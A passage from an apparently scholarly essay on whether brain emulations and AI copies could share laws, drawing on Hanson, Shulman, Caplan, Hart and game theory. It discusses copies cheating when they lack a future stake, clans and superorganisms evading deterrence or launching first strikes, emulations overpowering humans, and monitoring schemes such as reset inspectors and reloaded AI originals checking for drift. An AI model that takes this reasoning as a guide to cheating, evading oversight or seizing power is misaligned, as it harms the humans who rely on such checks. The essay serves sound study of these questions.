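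Grace thinks people already deal with organisations in this way. It is hard to find out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some widely shared set of values. A government could offer to reward companies for doing good in general, but it could not tell which of them had earned the reward. An AI's programmer might know its values well, but everyone else would have to trust the programmer.

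An emulation's values are easier to discern than those of the AI in Grace's example. Anyone who worked with Ben for years has a fair idea of what his emulation values, and testers like the ones Shulman describes could learn more. But they would need access to the copies, which a clan might refuse to outsiders. Knowing one Ben well also would not reveal what a clan of a billion Bens was planning together. Violations of rules are similarly hard to detect when they leave no trace. A pirate who runs stolen copies on a hidden machine is breaking a simple rule, but nobody sees her do it. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for acts that other people can observe, such as paying a debt or seizing a building.

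Grace's exception for an all-powerful first AI means her argument holds only if AI improves in steps, so that for a long time no single agent becomes more powerful than all of human society. If one did, outsiders might catch it breaking a rule but could not punish it. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* similarly said that Hanson's shared law must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. Hanson's emulation economy would meet Grace's condition if its thousand or so leading clans stayed rivals, but not if a few of them merged or one drove out the rest.

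### Whether laws outlast values

Hanson's 2016 essay adds an argument about how people today can affect the distant future. He compares them to someone standing in a river who wants to affect a friend many miles downstream. Splashing does nothing, because the river soon returns to its course. He thinks many attempts to change a society's values fail in the same way, since the values people express in politics respond to circumstances and fashion and may drift back. The ways people coordinate, such as living in the same places and sharing languages, laws and governments, are among the things that last longest. One person gains little by changing any of these alone.

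If that is right, a good property law might survive into a world of emulations even if a campaign for kindness would not. Hanson thinks institutions would carry over especially well to emulations because they are so like humans that they could fit into existing jobs, firms and cities. A society of conventional robots might replace these with something quite different.

Hanson acknowledges a drawback to this argument. Institutions last because they are hard to change, so few people are ever in a position to change them much. A law that lets owners treat emulations as property could also last. The contrast with values is less clear than in the river analogy, because some religions have taught recognisably similar values for longer than most governments have lasted. Hanson relies on general observations and does not measure how long laws and values each last.

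Hanson also says that a more effective way to influence the future is to fill it with creatures like oneself, as living things have done for billions of years by having offspring. For emulations, the equivalent is to have one's brain scanned and copied. He says that the people who are scanned, along with their parents and grandparents, could greatly influence the resulting emulations. So with emulations, the choice of whom to scan might shape the future at least as much as the choice of laws, by passing on a person's character and values.

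Emulations' speed makes it harder to judge whether a legal system will last. English common law is about 850 years old. If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, a legal system that lasted 850 years in their experience would last about ten months by the calendar. A biological human relying on it for her retirement would need it to last far longer, in the emulations' experience, than any law has lasted so far.

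### Immigrants who outnumber the natives

Natives usually outnumber arriving migrants and control the courts and police, but many still fear them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AIs to migrants at Davos in January 2026, warning of an "immigration crisis" in which AIs would take jobs, change cultures and perhaps have doubtful political loyalties, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

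The first emulations would be in a weaker position than any migrant. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that humans would at first control both whose brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke. He expected that most people, and therefore their legal systems, would not see emulations as human, so a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. Hanson's second premise is that natives should admit productive, law-abiding partners. On Caplan's account, humans would have little reason to offer emulations a law that both sides could accept, because they could get the work done without one.

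The positions could then reverse quickly. Hanson expects the number of emulations to grow towards trillions. One trillion would be about 125 for every living human. At a thousand times human speed, those 125 would together live through about 125,000 years for each year that one human lives. Humans would by then depend on a legal system that emulations ran. If humans had used their early advantage to keep emulations as property, they would be asking for legal protection that they had denied to emulations.

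Caplan also argued on Econlib that, because emulations run faster than humans, even a small risk of conflict in each generation of emulations adds up to a very high risk in one human generation. If a generation takes 25 years, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would go through a thousand generations while humans go through one. The table assumes, for illustration, that each generation of emulations has the same independent chance of attacking humans.

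| Chance in each emulation generation | Chance within one human generation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% |

The chances would not be independent. A peace that had lasted for a hundred generations would probably be sturdier than a new one, so the later risks would be lower. Caplan expects those risks to rise, because within a few generations emulations would have their own identity and social networks, and would see humans owning most of the wealth and contributing nothing. He also disagrees with Chalmers about which minds are safer. He thinks humans would stay in charge of AIs with robot-like minds, but emulations with human psychology would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met, because humans have often done such things to one another.

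Hanson accepts that emulations might go through a few thousand years of history in a few calendar years, and he thinks wars and revolutions among them are probably the main long-run danger to humans. But he expects typical emulations to have the temperament of people aged fifty or more, who commit fewer crimes and prefer peace to excitement. He also expects humans to have allies in retired emulations. After a century or two of work, an emulation's mind becomes too inflexible to compete, and it retires to a slow, cheap life on its savings. It would then need the same stable law as biological humans, though neither group would have any labour to withhold if the working emulations stopped upholding that law.

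## Whether rules can hold among minds that want different things

Hanson's argument works only if minds with different aims can keep the same rules. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought they could, even if all of them were wicked. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on ending war, he claimed that a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state if they were intelligent. Each devil needs general laws for its own protection but secretly intends to exempt itself. A well-designed constitution would set these intentions against one another so that the devils behaved in public as if they didn't have them. The claim comes from the essay's *First Supplement*, where Kant argues that nature produces harmony among people through their quarrels and against their will.

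Kant's devils are selfish, but they want to survive. In *Laws and Morals*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart considers worse devils, who would destroy others regardless of the harm to themselves. He thinks mutual restraint would be impossible among them. Threats work only on someone who has something to lose, so Kant's claim covers emulations who want to keep running but may not cover those who don't mind ending.

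In *Angels, Demons, Us* (2026), the legal philosopher Anna Lukina works out what Joseph Raz and Thomas Aquinas would have said about a society of demons. She concludes that on both accounts demons would find rules attractive, because rules would help them coordinate and escape prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the two copies' fight over one machine, each side does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Aquinas would have called the demons' rules law only in a secondary sense, because he thought law proper must serve the common good.

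In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1987) argued that a settlement resting only on self-interest or group interest is "a mere modus vivendi", a truce that holds only while circumstances happen to favour it. His example is the truce between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, when either faith would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become dominant. Rawls preferred an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies accept the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains that, in Rawls's view, people who agree in this way keep supporting the principles when the distribution of power changes.

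The distribution of power could change very quickly among emulations. Two clans of a million members each might agree not to raid each other's archives because each would lose more in a war than it could gain from a raid. Suppose one clan then has a good year and grows to ten million. If only self-interest held it back before, it now has little reason to keep the agreement. If its members think raiding is wrong, whether because of their religion or because they take promises seriously, they may keep it anyway. Human groups also grow at different rates, but usually over generations, which gives their neighbours time to adjust.

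*Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* argues, in reply to Rawls, that a democratic truce between self-interested parties can be robustly stable, and cites formal models of self-enforcing democracy. In such models, a party that loses an election accepts the result because it expects to do better by waiting for the next election than by fighting. For this to hold, the party must expect to still exist at the next election and care enough about it.

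### How much the future has to matter

Game theory gives a formula for how much is enough. Suppose Ann and Ben, emulations from different clans, swap work every week, and each can deliver good work or pass off something worthless. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets T, the temptation. Each trader gets R, the reward, when both are honest, and P, the punishment, when both cheat. T is larger than R, which is larger than P, and an honest trader with a cheating partner gets less than P. In a single swap, each trader therefore gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat.

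Now let them trade every week under a simple rule: each deals honestly until the other cheats, and never again after that. Let w be the weight Ann puts on next week's result compared with this week's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If w is 0.9, ten points next week are worth nine to her now, and ten points the week after are worth 8.1. If she and Ben stay honest, the value of all her weeks together is

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

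If she cheats now, she gets T this week and P in every later week, which comes to

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP / (1 − w).

Honesty is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − w) gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is what Ann gains this week by cheating instead of being honest. The bottom is how much her weekly payoff drops afterwards, from the temptation payoff T to the punishment payoff P. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

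| Weight on the future | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The weight Ann gives to next week's trade depends on how much she cares about next week and how likely she is to trade with Ben then. If the chance of another trade is 30%, the weight is at most 0.3 however patient she is, so she cheats.

A short-term copy that will end this evening doesn't care about next week, so she will cheat and get 5 rather than be honest and get 3. Giving her ten deals before the evening doesn't help if everyone knows which deal is the last. She will cheat in the tenth, so Ben has no future cooperation to protect in the ninth and will cheat too. She then has none to protect in the eighth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. This is a serious problem for Hanson, because short-term copies do most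 of the labor in his scenario. Making her clan liable for what she does could deter her, but only if she cares about her clan.

Rules should hold much better among longer-lived emulations. An emulation with good archives and steady work may expect to trade for centuries, so the weight she gives next week relative to this week could be very close to 1, probably closer than an elderly human's.

Trade between fast and slow minds is harder to sustain. Suppose an emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, deals with a human once a calendar month, and discounts the future by only 1% per year she experiences. She lives through about eighty-three years between deals, so her weight on the next deal is about 0.43, which is below the threshold. If she deals with another emulation once a month in her own time, the weight is about 0.999. She could be scrupulous with emulations and cheat humans even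 if she felt the same about both. Deals that grew in value each month would partly offset this. It would also help if the human could complain to the emulations she trades with and they stopped trading with her too.

Passing the threshold does not guarantee honesty. If Ann and Ben each expect the other to cheat, both cheat every week, and neither gains by being honest alone. The formula also assumes that they can notice cheating and agree on what counts as cheating.

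### Punishing together without a police force

Hadfield and Weingast describe a market with one seller and two buyers that shows how people might reach that agreement. In the version above with invented numbers, cheating one buyer saved the seller $60, and a boycott by both buyers cost it $80 the next month. The weight on the future matters here too, because the boycott deters the seller only if it values a dollar next month at more than 75 cents now.

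The harder problem is that the buyers want different things from the seller. Suppose Ann's clan and Ben's clan rent hardware from the same company. Ann talks to clients all day and regards any delay to her messages as cheating. Ben hardly notices delays but is furious if a backup is late. When Ann complains that the company has cheated her, Ben can't tell whether she is right by her own standards, and the company could not have predicted the complaint. Hadfield and Weingast assume that every buyer has such private standards, which outsiders cannot work out with reasonable effort. Their solution is a body, like the guild or the village elders, whose rulings on new cases everyone can predict. The buyers then boycott the seller whenever that body would call the seller's conduct wrongful, even if only one of them was harmed.

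Ben does not care about Ann, but he has a reason of his own to join a boycott on her behalf. If he refused, Ann and the company would conclude that the public rules no longer served him well enough to be worth defending. They would stop expecting joint boycotts, and the company could then cheat him as well.

Suppose, for example, that the service is worth $150 a month to Ben and costs him $100, and that the company can cheat him one month in five, making that month's service worthless. If nothing deters the company, he gains $20 in an average month. If the public rules cover half of what he regards as cheating, and the threat of a boycott deters all of that, he gains $35. Boycotting for a month costs him $20 and preserves a benefit of $15 in every later month, so he recovers the cost within two months if he is patient. If the rules covered only a tenth of what he regards as cheating, the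 benefit would be $3 a month and he would need seven months to recover the cost. Ben can therefore accept rules that often disagree with him, but he will not pay to defend them if they almost never help him.

This arrangement works only if buyers can see what the seller did. The rules must be general enough to cover cases nobody has listed, and stable enough that today's rulings are a guide to next year's. One body must have the last word, because otherwise a buyer who stays out of a boycott might only have read the rules differently. The people who run that body should have no stake in the result, and buyers need some way to explain their circumstances to it. Fuller had listed many of these qualities as marks of law. His fictional King Rex would fail to coordinate boycotts because nobody could predict his next ruling.

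This supports Kant quite strongly, since it does not rely on goodwill between the buyers or on any love of law. But it proves only that such an order could last once it existed, and does not explain how one would start. The rules also need to serve only those whose help the boycott requires. If two members of an elite can deter the seller between them, they can leave a peasant's complaints out of the rules. A biological pensioner whose purchases no longer matter to anyone could be in the same position.

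Emulations might also be unable to afford boycotts. A buyer in the model can go without the goods for a month. An emulation who boycotts the company that runs her has to move to another company or stop running, and on a subsistence wage she has no savings to cover the move. A clan with reserves could pay for its members' boycotts, so I expect boycotts to enforce rules better between clans than between individuals.

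### Hart's five facts

*Laws and Morals* starts with why people need rules. Hart argues that people who want to survive need rules that protect persons, property and promises. He derives this from five plain facts about human beings and their surroundings, and repeatedly points out that these facts could have been different. Most of them would be different for emulations.

Humans can easily hurt and kill one another, so their most important rules forbid violence. Hart notes that if humans became almost immune to attack by one another, as some animals with shells are, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. Backups would give emulations some of this protection. If someone smashes an emulation's hardware and her archive is five minutes old, she loses five minutes, which is closer to property damage than to murder. But a thief who takes the archive could hurt a thousand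 copies of her at once, which no attacker could do to a human. Emulations would therefore still need a rule against violence, and it would have to protect files as much as bodies. Backups also make offenders harder to deter, since one who has hidden an archive may not care much what a court does to the copy it catches.

Hart gives the most weight to approximate equality. No human is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help, and "even the strongest must sleep". This gives everyone a reason to accept mutual restraint. It also makes punishment practical, because offenders are usually weaker than everyone else combined. Copying removes both limits on the strong, because an emulation's copies can keep watch in shifts while she sleeps and give her the help that a human tyrant has to recruit from others.

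Where some are much stronger than others, Hart expected the weak to submit to the strong in return for protection. Several centres of power would form, sometimes fight, and accept rules only on matters they did not think worth fighting over. He thought relations between states had been like this for centuries. Clans of very different sizes might likewise settle rules about message formats and trade disputes but not about who gets the power stations. A thousand clans of similar size would come closer to Hart's condition of rough equality, with each clan in the place of an individual.

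Limited altruism means that people are neither angels nor devils. Angels would need no rules of restraint because they would never be tempted to harm one another. Clan loyalty could make emulations more like angels within their clan and more like devils towards outsiders. Members of a close clan might hardly need rules against theft. But a member who is ready to die for the clan could look to outsiders like one of Hart's reckless devils, since the threat of deletion would not stop her. To deter her, a penalty would have to take away something the clan wants, such as its hardware or its right to trade. The clan could then behave like one of Kant's devils, selfish but open to threats, even though its members were neither selfish nor afraid.

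Emulations don't need food, Hart's main example of a limited resource. Hart argues that crops are worth growing only if other people leave them alone, so every society needs some form of property, though not necessarily individual property. For emulations, hardware, energy and cooling would take the place of crops. Free copying would keep them scarce, and stealing a week of computing time from a poor emulation might kill her. Hart also argues that once people divide up their work, they need a way to bind themselves by promises. Emulations would depend on promises even more than humans do, since many would begin life owing money for the machine they run on.

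The last fact is limited understanding and strength of will. Most people can see that the rules benefit them, but everyone is sometimes tempted by a quick gain, and many would give in if nobody punished offenders. For Hart, punishment serves mainly to reassure people who would obey anyway that others will not take advantage of them. Employers could choose emulations with unusually strong wills and copy them when they were rested and in a good mood, which should help. However, a short-term copy who cheats in her last hour may be correct that cheating benefits her.

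Copying also undermines Hart's expectation that willing cooperators will normally outnumber any likely combination of offenders. If 1% of a million human clerks would take money from an unlocked account, the other 990,000 can help catch the ten thousand who do. A million copies of one clerk, all woken from the same archive this morning, will probably make much the same choice, so there might be no thieves or nearly a million. The copies would have slightly different mornings, so the result would rarely be quite that extreme, but a court that could easily handle the usual number of human thieves might be overwhelmed if most of the copies stole.

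Hart takes a position between Kant and Rawls on motives. He thinks people can accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, habit, or a wish to do as others do, without believing it morally binds them. But he thinks the system is most stable when they do believe this.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) examines a rare case of people from different cultures living under the same rules with no enforcement. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York had immunity, so until late 2002 they could leave parking tickets unpaid without penalty. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million in fines. At the start of the study there were about 1,700 diplomats from 149 countries, and most of their missions were within a mile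 of the UN.

In October 2002, the city gained permission to take away the diplomatic plates of any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by over 98%. The table gives the yearly number of unpaid violations per diplomat for five missions.

| Mission | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
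| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 |

Fisman and Miguel compared these records with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country, compiled mostly from surveys of experts and investors. After adjusting for the size of the mission, they estimate that diplomats from a country as clean as Norway had about 80% fewer violations than diplomats from one as corrupt as Nigeria. Differences in national income did not explain the pattern. Still, home norms are only a rough guide to how diplomats behave. The raw correlation between the index and violations per diplomat was only about 0.18, Kuwait had the worst record though it was not especially corrupt, and some countries with middling scores had no unpaid tickets.

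The results support both sides of the dispute about emulations. Enforcement changed behaviour almost at once among people whose values had not changed, as Kant and Hanson would expect. But some diplomats obeyed for years when nothing forced them to, and the link between parking violations and corruption at home was proportionally about as strong after enforcement as before. The stakes were also low, and the city was far stronger than any driver. Traffic officers could identify a car's owner from its number plate, whereas an emulation who steals an archive may leave no comparable trace. The people writing the tickets mostly did their jobs, so the study provides little evidence about a society in which the enforcers would also cheat if they could.

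Copying would make differences in norms matter much more. The diplomats came from many countries, so good and bad records offset each other, and the total was roughly 30,000 unpaid tickets a year. If copies of one person had filled all 1,700 posts, there might have been no unpaid tickets, but copies of someone with the average record of the worst mission would have run up about 424,000.

Fisman and Miguel also followed individual diplomats over time. Violations rose the longer diplomats stayed in New York, and rose proportionally fastest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started from a much lower base. This looks like good habits wearing away where nobody enforces the rules. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between individual diplomats. If the erosion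 is real, it should worry emulations more than humans. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through five thousand years in five calendar years without enforcement, which would give the habits she was scanned with far longer to wear away.

### Laws copied from abroad

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) studied what happens when a law moves to people who did not develop it. They sorted 49 countries by how each had acquired its modern legal system, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Ten, including England, France and Germany, had largely developed their own, and the other 39 had imported theirs. The researchers called an imported system receptive if the country had adapted the law to local conditions or its people already knew the basic principles, and judged 28 of the 39 unreceptive.

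Japan introduced Western law gradually from the 1870s, looked at French models before settling mainly on German ones, and left room in its codes for local custom. Colombia, by contrast, copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped a rule requiring state approval for new corporations while such rules were still common in Europe, then adopted one at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed theirs.

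Berkowitz and colleagues measured how well each legal system worked by combining ratings from 1980 to 1995 of courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. Receptive importers scored about as well as countries that had made their own law, while unreceptive importers scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The gap was about 0.87 standard deviations in another set of ratings, from 1997 and 1998. Whether a country had English, French, German or Scandinavian law mattered less than how it had received that law.

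These numbers cannot establish that a poor fit caused the bad results. The researchers had to judge which countries were receptive, and they tested only a few alternative classifications. They also controlled for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but only four of the 28 unreceptive importers belonged to it, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries. This makes it hard to separate the effect of an ill-fitting law from other differences between rich and poor countries. Some receptive importers were also colonies where European settlers brought a law they already knew and took power from the people living there.

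Like those settlers, emulations would arrive already knowing the law, which helps Hanson's case for carrying over existing institutions. They would lose some of that advantage as their lives grew less like the ones the law was written for. Berkowitz and colleagues point out that even a rule against stealing leaves open whether someone may take from a common pool or pick up an object that seems abandoned. Among emulations, the abandoned object might be the stored mind of a bankrupt stranger, and a judge trained on human cases would have to decide whether waking her was theft, kidnapping or rescue.

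## Whether copies could coordinate by shared values instead

If the members of a clan of copies all wanted the same thing, they might have no disputes for a judge to decide. Shulman argues that competition would favour such clans, and that their members could work together even where no court could reach them. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk given at Oxford that January, Shulman (2010) made the same argument about any software that could do human work and copy itself, and compared the resulting groups to social insects.

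### What a clan gains when its members accept deletion

People work better at some hours than at others, and not at all while they sleep. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when she worked best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short task. When the task ends, the employer deletes the copy and gives her hardware to the next one. If a translator manages 1,000 words in her best hour but averages 400 an hour over the whole day and night, this would raise the output of one machine from 9,600 words a day to 24,000. Shulman thinks the method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could save a new state after she has done the background reading and start copies from that state.

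Deletion also makes it affordable to experiment with training. A clan could train 1,000 copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next round, and delete the other 999. Keeping those 999 running at $10,000 a year each would cost almost $10 million a year, and every further round would add as much again. Some of the training methods discovered this way would work only on one person's brain, so a clan that had run many rounds would have an advantage that others could not simply imitate.

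The same willingness to end would keep a clan's values uniform. A copy comes out of loyalty testing with known motives, but her experiences then start to change them. If she agrees to end after a limited time, a new copy made from the tested state can replace her before the change matters.

Shulman's argument requires some people to find this acceptable, and he cites a 2009 survey of philosophers as a sign that some do. The survey asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. As Shulman notes, the question concerned a person's successor, whereas a superorganism also needs its members to care about copies who split off earlier and live alongside them. Answering a survey is also much easier than submitting to deletion.

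He has a better argument for expecting care between such copies. Suppose Ann is about to make copies B and C, and cares equally about both but about nobody else. If B could give up one hour to save C ten, Ann would want B to do it, but a selfish B would refuse. Ann therefore has a selfish reason to train herself, before copying, to be someone whose copies will look after one another, though she might not succeed.

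Competition would let a clan with a modest advantage take over a profession. In the market for contract lawyers described earlier, pay falls to the $10,000 a year that each lawyer costs to run. Suppose a clan that deletes and restores its members freely gets 20% more work from the same hardware. It can keep adding copies until an ordinary lawyer's work sells for $8,333 a year. Every other lawyer then falls $1,667 a year short of her running costs and has no savings to cover the gap.

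A government could forbid the practice, but Shulman expects countries that allowed it to outgrow those that did not. If two economies start out equal, and one doubles every four weeks and the other every five, the first is about six times as large after a year. A milder law, banning only deletion without consent, could help the superorganisms, because an ordinary firm would have to keep paying $10,000 a year for each worker it no longer needed, while a firm whose workers consented to deletion would not.

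### Restraint in copying

Shulman describes two situations in which shared values would do what law could not easily do. In one, a clan has spent heavily on improving its members. If an improved emulation copies herself without limit, wages fall to the cost of upkeep and nobody recovers the investment. Patents and copyright might help, but he expects people to be more tempted to pirate emulations than they have ever been to pirate software, because businesses spend a much larger share of their budgets on labour than on software.

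With the lawyers' numbers, a clan that had the market to itself and stopped at the most profitable size, 25,000 copies, would have $250 million a year left after upkeep, enough to repay a $500 million training programme in two years. Suppose one member secretly makes one more copy and keeps the $10,000 it earns above its upkeep. The extra lawyer lowers everyone's pay by about 40 cents, which adds up to $10,000 across 25,000 lawyers, so the clan as a whole gains nothing. A self-interested member would still make the copy, because she gains $10,000 and loses only 40 cents of her own pay. If enough members do the same, the surplus disappears. A member who cares only about the clan's total has no reason to make the copy, so the clan doesn't need a court to stop her.

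This restrains the clan's own members but not outsiders. A pirate who has stolen an archive doesn't care about the clan's total. The stolen copy might refuse to work for him if she knew where she was, but he controls everything she sees. He can tell her she is at home in her clan, and restart her from the archive whenever she grows suspicious. Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even emulations who would never steal from their own copies need property rights to stop the copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them.

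### A war that kills nine attackers in ten

The other situation is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Self-concerned individuals live in one, and a superorganism lives in the other. Whichever power strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation then kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

Suppose Ann, a citizen of the first power, values her life in peacetime at 1 and her death at 0. An attack would leave her a 10% chance of living, so she would favour it only if victory made her life more than ten times as good. Even a great deal of conquered territory is unlikely to do that for her or her neighbours.

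A superorganism might have a million members who want their group to grow and don't mind which of them carry it on. An attack might leave it with 100,000 members, no rival, and the hardware and energy of both sides. If it can double its numbers every month, it will have a million members again in a little over three months and can then keep growing into territory it could not have had in peacetime. Shulman says that for such a group the loss would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions and replacements.

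Some of this difference comes from backups and would exist without any shared values. If Ann's archive survives in a bunker and somebody will pay to run it, she loses only a few hours of memory in the war, and she too may find war tempting. The superorganism's members differ from her in that they don't care whether their own archives are among those restored.

The example also includes only two powers. If there were ten, the victor would spend three months at a fraction of its former strength, while eight undamaged rivals could attack it. Its enemies could also target things the group does value. A superorganism that accepts the deaths of 900,000 members might still greatly fear losing its chip factories or every archive of its tested state, since it could not regrow without them.

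So deterrence might still work between superorganisms, though it would need different targets. But the example gives other clans no reason to welcome shared values in their neighbours, because it shows a group using its unity to breach the peace on the largest possible scale. Hanson doesn't dispute that coordination brings huge gains in war, but he doubts that an army needs shared values to get them, and human armies have long managed with unwilling conscripts.

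### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Shulman also proposes a way to keep the peace. Suppose two countries, each run by a different superorganism, both want to stop developing a dangerous weapon. Neither will sign a treaty without inspections, but neither wants foreign inspectors to learn the layout of its defences.

He suggests a joint team that includes copies from each side. The team runs inside a program that protects its minds from tampering and whose code anyone can read. Its members all watch the same sensor feeds, and each has a separate way to raise the alarm, so neither side's inspectors can silence the other's. Messages out of the team must be short and public, which makes it hard to hide coded information in them. The operators also return the inspectors to their saved states at regular intervals, so that inspectors can't carry away what they learned about the defences.

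The two countries don't need to share any values for this to work. Each has to trust only its own copy, whom it has tested thoroughly and who has little reason to take a bribe if she won't remember it tomorrow. Shared values within each clan provide honest officials, which legal systems have always found hard to get, and a rule provides order between the clans.

However, an inspector whose memory is reset every morning will not notice a weapons programme that grows slowly over a year unless somebody keeps records for her, and the record keeper has to be trustworthy too. The team can also watch only the computers it knows about, so it would miss emulations designing a weapon on a hidden machine.

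More superorganisms could join the same arrangement until it covered the world. Shulman calls the result a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A world government could be a singleton, but Bostrom thought one could also arise if all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and it paid outsiders to join. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one.

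Shulman writes that a government with billions of copies of one loyal officer, perhaps one for every other resident, could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The equipment would be the same in both cases, so the outcome would depend on whose mind the government copied and what that person was loyal to.

Bostrom points out that a singleton need not be uniform. Its inhabitants could pursue their own aims and elect their rulers, and they could presumably still use contracts and courts. But Hanson's clans obey the law partly because other clans can punish them, whereas nobody outside a singleton could punish it. A badly run country today can lose citizens to its neighbours, fall behind them or learn from their example. Bostrom notes that none of these would correct a bad singleton, which might use surveillance to last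 forever.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a more recent AI counterpart to resetting officials to prevent drift. Decision-makers would give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and reload the original to check its successors for drift. The author is not very confident that anyone will do this. A reloaded original would catch a successor that had become corrupt, but it might also object to one that had learned something, because it would know nothing discovered since its creation.

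### Hanson's doubts about scale and resetting

Hanson began his October 2011 reply to Shulman by arguing that values are more unified in a single brain than in a family or a species, and in a team or firm than in a nation. In both the evolution of species and human organisations, he sees successful systems often enforcing loyalty on a small scale but achieving much less of it on larger ones. He therefore expects the same of emulations.

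Loyalty does tend to be weaker in larger groups, but this may have more to do with kinship than with size. The trillions of cells in a human body cooperate closely, and they carry almost identical genes. Large ant colonies hold together because their members are close relatives. Copies of one person would be more alike than ants, so the loose loyalty within nations is weak evidence of how copies would behave. But ant colonies also fight each other, and closeness among copies of one person is no reason to expect loyalty to copies of someone else.

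Hanson's explanation for the pattern is more persuasive than the pattern itself. When parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system can share with little effort, and he doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. Copying an emulation doesn't require separating them, because the copy gets the whole brain, values included. The clan would need to separate them later, when it wants to keep the skills a copy has learned but restore her original loyalties.

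A clan that resets a copy completely loses the skills she has learned. Suppose a copy works on a long lawsuit, and the clan replaces her with a fresh one every evening. If each day's work leaves half an hour of notes to read, after sixteen days her replacement needs a full eight-hour day to catch up. The clan could instead save her at the end of each week with everything she knows, as Shulman suggests for jobs that need preparation, but that would also save any change in her loyalties, so the clan would have to test her again. Hanson adds that copies who have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind. A clan that insists on a single template would then get someone fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist.

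Some later writers expect AI systems to escape this difficulty. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers are all copies of one AI and whose central mind continually absorbs what they learn, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its own parameters. Patel was only about 25% sure that this roughly described such firms. The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* goes further and argues that minds able to merge in this way would not need contracts, prices or property, just as the two halves of a brain don't. Readers objected that copies which learn by changing their own parameters may become incompatible. One added that a copy with its own instructions, documents and secrets is a separate agent, so bargaining would be needed again.

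Patel says the essay is not about emulations. Hanson's objection is much stronger for emulations than for AI, because engineers who had copied a brain without understanding it could not pick out what it learned last week and write that into another brain.

### Nine copies and two servers

Minds with matching values can still coordinate badly, as Hanson noted, and recent experiments with AI agents illustrate how this can happen even when they agree about the facts. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine identical agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. One server could complete six jobs and the other could complete two. The first had just recovered from a failure, and the agents saw a record proving that it worked again.

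| Agents choosing the recovered server | Agents choosing the other | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 |

When the agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and knew that the recovery would last, all nine chose the recovered server in all 24 trials, leaving the other server idle. An agent that foresaw this would have done better to choose the idle server, but if all nine had reasoned this way, they would have completed only two jobs.

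Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to complete its own job, so the agents had no common goal. A common goal alone would not have solved the problem, because nine copies who all wanted eight completed jobs would still have to work out which of them should use which server. If each chose at random, with a 70% chance of picking the recovered server, they would complete about 7.4 jobs on average. To complete eight every time, they would need some difference between them and a rule for using it, such as numbering themselves and sending the last two to the smaller server. In two other models, giving the agents distinct numbers without any instructions was enough to spread them out and raise the number of completed jobs.

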